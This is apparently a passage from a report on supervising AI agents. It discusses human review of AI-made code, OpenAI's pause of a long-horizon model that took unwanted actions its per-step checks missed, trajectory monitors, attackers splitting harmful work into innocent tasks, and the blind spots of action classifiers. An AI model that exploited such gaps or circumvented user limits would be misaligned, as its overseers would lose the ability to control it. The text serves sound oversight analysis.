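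This is the most independent of the detailed studies, because the company supplied data but took no part in the analysis. The output estimate compares developers with colleagues whose AI use did not change at the same time. The review figures have no such comparison, because they describe one company over time. He and colleagues consider that company unusually favourable to AI.

The evidence from public code is more mixed, and review habits vary a lot between projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Only the contributors with the strongest signs of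 automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, had clearly lower review rates, which fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before anyone used agents, so AI cannot explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which covers different projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

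OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from real use on whether approving each step prevents an unacceptable outcome. The company had given a limited number of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. The controls mostly judged one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved, and that a persistent model can learn what a step check overlooks.

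OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity.

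This shows that a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable, and that this happens outside constructed tests. We can't tell how often it happens, because OpenAI published neither the number of replays nor the monitor's catch rate. It also gave no false-alarm rate for the monitor's first version, which it describes as deliberately conservative. The company had designed its new tests around failures it had already seen and had retrained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, so the monitor may account for only part of the improvement. By July 2026, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier, but that is a short time in which to observe a rare event.

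An earlier OpenAI system reviewed the actions of the company's internal coding agents after the fact. IT Brief Australia reports that in five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. That is encouraging, but the record would not show harm that both employees and the system missed.

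People can exploit the gap on purpose. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split harmful work into small, innocent-looking tasks and gave them to the model without the full context.

A company that supplies a model to other businesses often cannot see the sequence of actions an agent takes. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, so its figures for those agents describe isolated actions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate a job of 200 actions would contain 1.6 irreversible ones on average.

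### Fairness and the environment

None of these companies' accounts describes checking each step for fairness or emissions, though such checks may exist elsewhere, such as in a firm's purchasing software. Auto mode has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services without reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.

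Users can add their own rules in plain language, so a council could in principle write one about emissions. The classifier would have trouble applying it because it doesn't receive what the agent's tools return, such as the emissions figure in a bidder's brochure. The running total in the council's ledger would be a more reliable check.

Purchasing also lacks some of what makes coding agents easy to supervise. Anthropic notes that people can test, compare and review software before they release it, whereas a message to a bidder takes effect as soon as it arrives. A rule that every bidder must get the same information would also have the same blind spot as the rule on emissions. The classifier would see every answer the agent sent but none of the bidders' questions, so it could detect that two bidders had received different answers but not whether they had asked the same thing.
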